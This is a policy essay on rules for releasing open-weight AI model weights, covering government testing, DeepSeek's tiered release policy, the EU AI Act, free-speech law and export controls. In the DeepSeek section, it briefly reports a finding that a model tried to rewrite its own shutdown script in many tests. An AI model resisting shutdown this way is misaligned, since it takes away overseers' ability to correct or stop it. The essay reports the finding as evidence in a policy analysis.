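Access to weights lets governments gather evidence they could not easily get otherwise. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private software test that the model could not have seen in training, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. When METR evaluates closed models, by contrast, it depends on the developer for access and sometimes for permission to publish.

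Open weights also help outside researchers. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let them do independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and AISI's Model Transparency team uses open weights for some of its work. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers also need the training data, which developers usually withhold, to trace where a model's biases come from or to check whether it had already seen the test questions.

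Many people want open-weight models, although nobody has a good count of users. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that the larger version of gpt-oss had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. That number is only a rough sign of demand, because one person can download a model many times and one company can serve thousands of people from a single copy.

The savings are easier to measure. AISI compared what models cost on hacking tasks that they always solved:

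| Open model | Cost per task | Similar closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

At the developers' advertised prices, the open models were about 2.5 and 45 times cheaper. Openness may explain only part of the difference, since a company can also charge less because its model is more efficient or to win customers. Low prices help attackers as well as defenders. Users of open weights also avoid the cost of training a model themselves. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

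The evidence on defence consists mostly of individual cases. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The networking company Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital cannot adapt in the week it can take a ransomware gang to change its tactics.

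Neither of them has measured the balance of benefits and risks, and a fair measurement would hold both to the same standard. It would cover how well Hugging Face could have defended itself with a closed model, and how quickly hospitals put an open-weight model to use compared with attackers using the same model. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests speed matters a great deal, because it exploited flaws whose fixes existed but had not yet reached users.

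## Rules proposed for releasing model weights

Any rule on publishing weights has to specify who must prove what, and whether they must do so before or after release. Developers can publish untested models if the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas a developer who has to prove that a model is safe must keep the weights private until someone accepts the proof. Most proposals since 2024 fall between these two positions, and several specify only who must prove what or only when.

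### Washington's plan to watch first

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to study models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to let developers keep publishing weights while officials collected evidence, compared it with thresholds of risk, and prepared to act if a model crossed one. They might then restrict access to weights, among other measures.

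NTIA put the burden of proof on the government and would let releases continue in the meantime. The plan was structured as an if-then commitment, but NTIA left the thresholds for later, so nobody could tell what evidence would have led to a restriction. Monitoring published models would also reveal a danger too late to stop the release of the first model that had it, so officials would have to rely on earlier tests of closed models.

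President Trump revoked the executive order six months after the report appeared. The government still does part of the first task through CAISI, which tests open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. But when the dispute over open weights resumed in July 2026, neither side's main statement mentioned a threshold that officials had set under the plan.

Some people still hold NTIA's position, including a researcher named Ho. According to the legal scholar Nita Farahany, Ho thinks governments should slow down and gather evidence. People who worry about bias favour open weights, which researchers can examine, while people who worry about catastrophe favour closed models. Ho thinks neither group has the evidence to support its choice.

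### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. The Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese companies that it suspected of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare. The officials complained about copying and did not base their complaint on a test showing that Kimi K3 was dangerous.

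More than 230 companies and organisations answered with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and said that openness allows "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". They admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find and repair more faults than one company can.

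On a strict reading of the letter, anyone who wants a restriction must justify it with evidence of harm after release. This is close to the claim that rules should wait for observed harm, which is hardest to defend for things that cannot be recalled, such as released weights. The signatories did not say whether they meant this, and a milder reading is also possible, because they asked for public investment in evaluation frameworks and "demonstrated" might include a demonstration in a laboratory.

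Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because it would be unlikely to apply to criminals and terrorists. He proposed instead that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

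Amodei also rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants models tested before release to answer such questions. A test can show whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, but it can't show how long a vaccine would take to make or how quickly hospitals would repair their software. Regulators would also need separate evidence about defences.

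His proposal requires developers to produce evidence before release but does not specify what happens if the results are bad. If developers may publish anyway, the test only informs people, but if an official may forbid publication, the proposal is a licensing system for the most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* is clearer. It calls a ban a "terrible idea" but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Under that rule, a developer who could not make published weights acceptably safe would have to keep them private.

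Both sides had money at stake. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power for them, Hugging Face hosts them, and Andreessen Horowitz, Casado's firm, invests in AI companies. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. The White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. But OpenAI and Google also earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, and both signed after first abstaining, so a company's business model does not fully predict its position. Amodei's proposal would apply to Anthropic's own models too, although complying would cost less for a company that already runs such tests than for a newcomer.

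### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on serious risks, which sets out when the company will withhold weights. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, though users had saved copies. The details below come from press accounts, and DeepSeek may still change the document.

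The policy covers four areas of risk:

- hacking
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves.

DeepSeek makes separate decisions about offering a model through its own service and publishing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that approval for the service does not carry over to the weights. In each area, the company compares a new model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models.

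| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A "red-line analysis", measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

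The red lines are dangers DeepSeek will not accept at any tier where it checks for them. The company bases them on a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. Because DeepSeek rates each area separately, a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still face the strictest conditions for hacking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

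DeepSeek's service has filters that block some harmful requests and answers, but people who download the weights don't get those filters, so the company tests each model without them before publishing it. In a recent evaluation, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of tests with the filters on and 40 per cent with them off. A regulator who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate what the published version might do. Testing without filters is still milder than OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, in which researchers trained the model to be more dangerous.

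Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, security, law and product, and may invite outside experts. The company also separates the people who test models from those who manage releases. It requires each model's documentation to name the risks staff assessed and give the reasons for publishing. But it relies on expert judgement where a regulator might want fixed limits, and it has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek's staff therefore have to prove only to colleagues that a very capable model is safe enough before they release it.

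### A baseline that moves

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have already released. Suppose a test scores models on hacking ability and the red line is at 90 (the figures here are invented). The table shows how three events would change a new model's rating.

| Situation | Strongest open model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 80 | 60 | L2 |
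| After DeepSeek publishes that model | 60 | 80 | 58 | L1 |
| After closed developers improve their models | 60 | 100 | 85 | L2 |
| After a careless rival publishes a model that scores 95 | 95 | 100 | 92 | L1 |

A model that scores 58 would have been L2 at the start, but one release makes it ordinary. A model that scores 85 would have been L3 when the best closed model scored 80, but becomes L2 without getting any safer. The new model in the last row is over the red line but is only L1, and the policy does not require a red-line analysis at that level. A single release by a company with no safety policy can therefore lower the standard for every company that uses this kind of comparison.

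This could happen quickly. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better than the slightly older DeepSeek V4 Pro in AISI's hacking tests that July. If DeepSeek had then wanted to publish another model at V4 Pro's level, that model would have counted as L1 for hacking under its policy.

The design makes sense because withholding a model that scores 92 does little to stop an attacker if anyone can already download one that scores 95. But the same argument applies to every later release, so small increases in capability can add up to a large one. A newer model may also be smaller or easier to retrain than an existing model with similar scores, which puts the same ability within reach of more people.

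DeepSeek seems to have recognized part of the problem. The technology journalist 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company's risk estimates record a model's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal one, and that DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. This policy would stop the model in the last row if the staff who estimate the risk treat the cumulative total as a reason to refuse. A stricter rule would check every model against the red line, regardless of what else people can download, or compare it with the strongest open model as of a fixed date. With either method, the company could see how far the total had risen since it began counting.

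### Europe's exemption

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of general-purpose models who publish the weights under a free and open licence. They need not prepare the technical documents that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. A common approximation for the amount of computing is:

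operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion such weights on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion pieces would put it just over, although its abilities would be almost the same.

Distillation makes the threshold even less reliable. Amodei describes it as much more efficient than training a model from scratch, so a distilled model could match a much more expensive one while staying below the threshold. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but officials have to learn about those abilities first, and an exempt developer has fewer documents to show them.

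The Act lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. That would end access to a closed model, but people who had already downloaded an open model could still use it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue more generally in *Beyond the Binary* that current rules are not equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

The proposals so far divide the burden of proof as follows.

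| Proposal | Who must show what | When | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | The government must show that the risk has crossed a threshold | Before any restriction, while releases continue | The government |
| Industry letter, 2026 | Supporters of a restriction must show real harm | After release | Not stated |
| Amodei, 2026 | The developer of a capable model must produce test results | Before release | Not stated |
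| DeepSeek, 2026 | Its staff must show a safety margin for the most capable models | Before release | A company committee |
| EU AI Act | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks above a computing threshold | Throughout the model's life | The European Commission |

Only the EU has given an outside body power over the developer's assessment of a model, but the trigger for its rules is based on computing power rather than danger. DeepSeek chose a better trigger, but it assesses its own models.

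### Licences and free speech

A government that could forbid the release of model weights after a bad test result would be running a licensing system. In the United States, that would raise a First Amendment question, because courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. Lawyers disagree about whether model weights count as speech.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that the First Amendment mostly does not protect model weights as speech. Programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, but nobody reads billions of weights, which serve mainly as instructions for a machine. Another article in Lawfare argues that a law could restrict transmitting weights because of the dangerous things they enable, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on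 source code.

An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to count as "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and limited no more speech than necessary. The article accepts that some regulation of AI systems would still be lawful.

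Whether judges treat model weights as protected speech could decide who has the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove that a film lacks protection. If the same rule applied to weights, Congress could not make the developer prove safety and let an agency take as long as it liked. The agency would have to quickly justify each refusal.

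Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. This is good advice even if they are not, because a short deadline for the agency, written reasons for its decisions and a quick appeal would also protect developers from an official who tried to block a release by delaying it. The deadline would still have to leave enough time for testing.

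A duty to test and report is easier to defend than a licence, but also weaker, because the developer remains free to publish. A legislature might begin with the duty and let an agency block a release only when test results cross a threshold stated in the law. Developers would then know in advance what they could not publish, which a fair licensing system also requires.

### Export controls

Governments use export controls to keep dangerous technology from foreign rivals, and officials have tried to apply them to AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule covering advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models, but it excluded models whose weights were already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that this exclusion left most open-source AI development outside the controls. A developer needed a licence to send the weights of a covered closed model to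 certain countries, but could have avoided this requirement by publishing the weights. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The order was clumsy because it cut off Americans too, but it worked at once. The same order to a company that had published its model's weights would not have stopped people who already had them from using the model.

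Khawam concludes that export controls can work only at the right points in the supply chain. Amodei prefers to control chips and chipmaking equipment, because companies can't train the most powerful models without them. He also wants governments to stop large-scale distillation. Both measures act before a model exists, so they avoid the problem of recalling weights after release. But they are crude, because a chip control slows the training of harmless and dangerous models alike, and officials can't use a model's test results to decide whether to apply it.

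An article in Just Security opposes export controls on the open models themselves. It argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. This objection is strong against controls on all open-weight models but weaker against a narrow rule for a model that had failed a test for biological risk, because the rule would be meant to end open access to that model.

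### China's undecided position

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government's choices matter more here than any American rule about publication. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. He also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the remark about open source in isolation, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

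The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He suggests the government may allow the releases because they win goodwill and customers abroad, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and put pressure on expensive American rivals. Chinese companies also have too few chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks hacking that threatens Chinese interests could.

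In 2026, China showed signs of moving away from open weights. CNAS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discussed draft Chinese export controls that suggested such a move was possible. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download.

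Export controls would not necessarily make these models safer. A government can withhold a model to prevent misuse or to keep an advantage over its rivals, and it could still use the model itself. But China's technical advisers have taken misuse seriously. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the country's most influential AI standards body has responded to the spread of open models with a framework that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

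### Whether restriction can wait

A government can usually add limits on a closed model after its release, as Anthropic's overnight shutdown showed, but it can limit an open-weight model only before the weights are published. People who oppose early limits often assume that a government can always add them later.

Suppose a developer publishes a model with a dangerous ability, researchers need three months to confirm the danger, and a legislature needs another twelve to pass a law. If some developer publishes a similar model every three months, there will be five more by the time the law takes effect. The law could stop the seventh model, but six would remain in circulation. Opponents could then correctly argue that the seventh adds almost no risk. Waiting for evidence therefore weakens the case for restricting releases later.

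A restriction that comes too late for the ability that prompted it can still be worth having if abilities keep growing, because the next model may be able to do something the six published models cannot. But the published models can also become more dangerous without a new release, as people train them further or connect them to better software.

Users come to depend on the models too. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The report finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The comparison is more about reliance on a foreign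 supplier than about misuse, and models may be easier to replace than radio masts, but it supports Collingridge's narrower point that a technology becomes harder to control over time.

Withholding weights is easier to reverse than releasing them. A developer who holds back weights in December can publish them in March, and loses three months of benefits. This favours a short delay for testing, just as irreversibility favoured restricting first in case (b) of the worked example. It doesn't justify an indefinite ban, because the lost benefits grow each month and an agency may be slow to admit that a model is harmless.

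### Whether one country's testing rule helps

The other common objection is that a national rule achieves nothing if foreign companies keep publishing. Suppose a developer covered by the rule would publish a dangerous model in month A, and a developer outside it would publish an equally capable one in month B. Blocking the covered model delays the danger by B − A months if B is later than A, and otherwise not at all. Because Chinese companies are ahead in open weights, a rule that applied only to American developers would usually delay the danger little, if at all.

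A ban could also do harm. A second article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and governments around the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar argument about domestic rules that penalise openness. These objections are much stronger against a ban than against a test. A two-week delay for testing is unlikely to drive a company's users to a rival, unless the test leads to a refusal.

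R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether a limit on one provider controls an ability or only decides who can use it easily. Claude Mythos, a closed American model, found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser in April 2026. By October, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was turning Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. These are different tasks, but keeping Claude Mythos closed did not keep this general kind of skill from attackers for long.

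Testing models is useful whatever other countries do, though it doesn't prevent a release. If American officials test a closed model in January, they learn roughly what a Chinese open-weight model may be able to do by the summer, and defenders in every country can use the warning. The officials can also test foreign weights as soon as they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

A country can extend its rule by applying it to everyone who sells or hosts a model within its borders. If the United States did this, foreign developers who wanted American customers would have a reason to test their models before release. The rule would do very little about a company that did not need those customers. Amodei's objection to a ban also applies, because an attacker can download the weights from a server in another country.

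Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible, because an epidemic would threaten China too. DeepSeek's policy and the Chinese standards framework already cover biological misuse, so an agreement could begin with a shared test for it. Agreeing on tests for hacking would be harder, since each government may want its own companies' models to be good at it.
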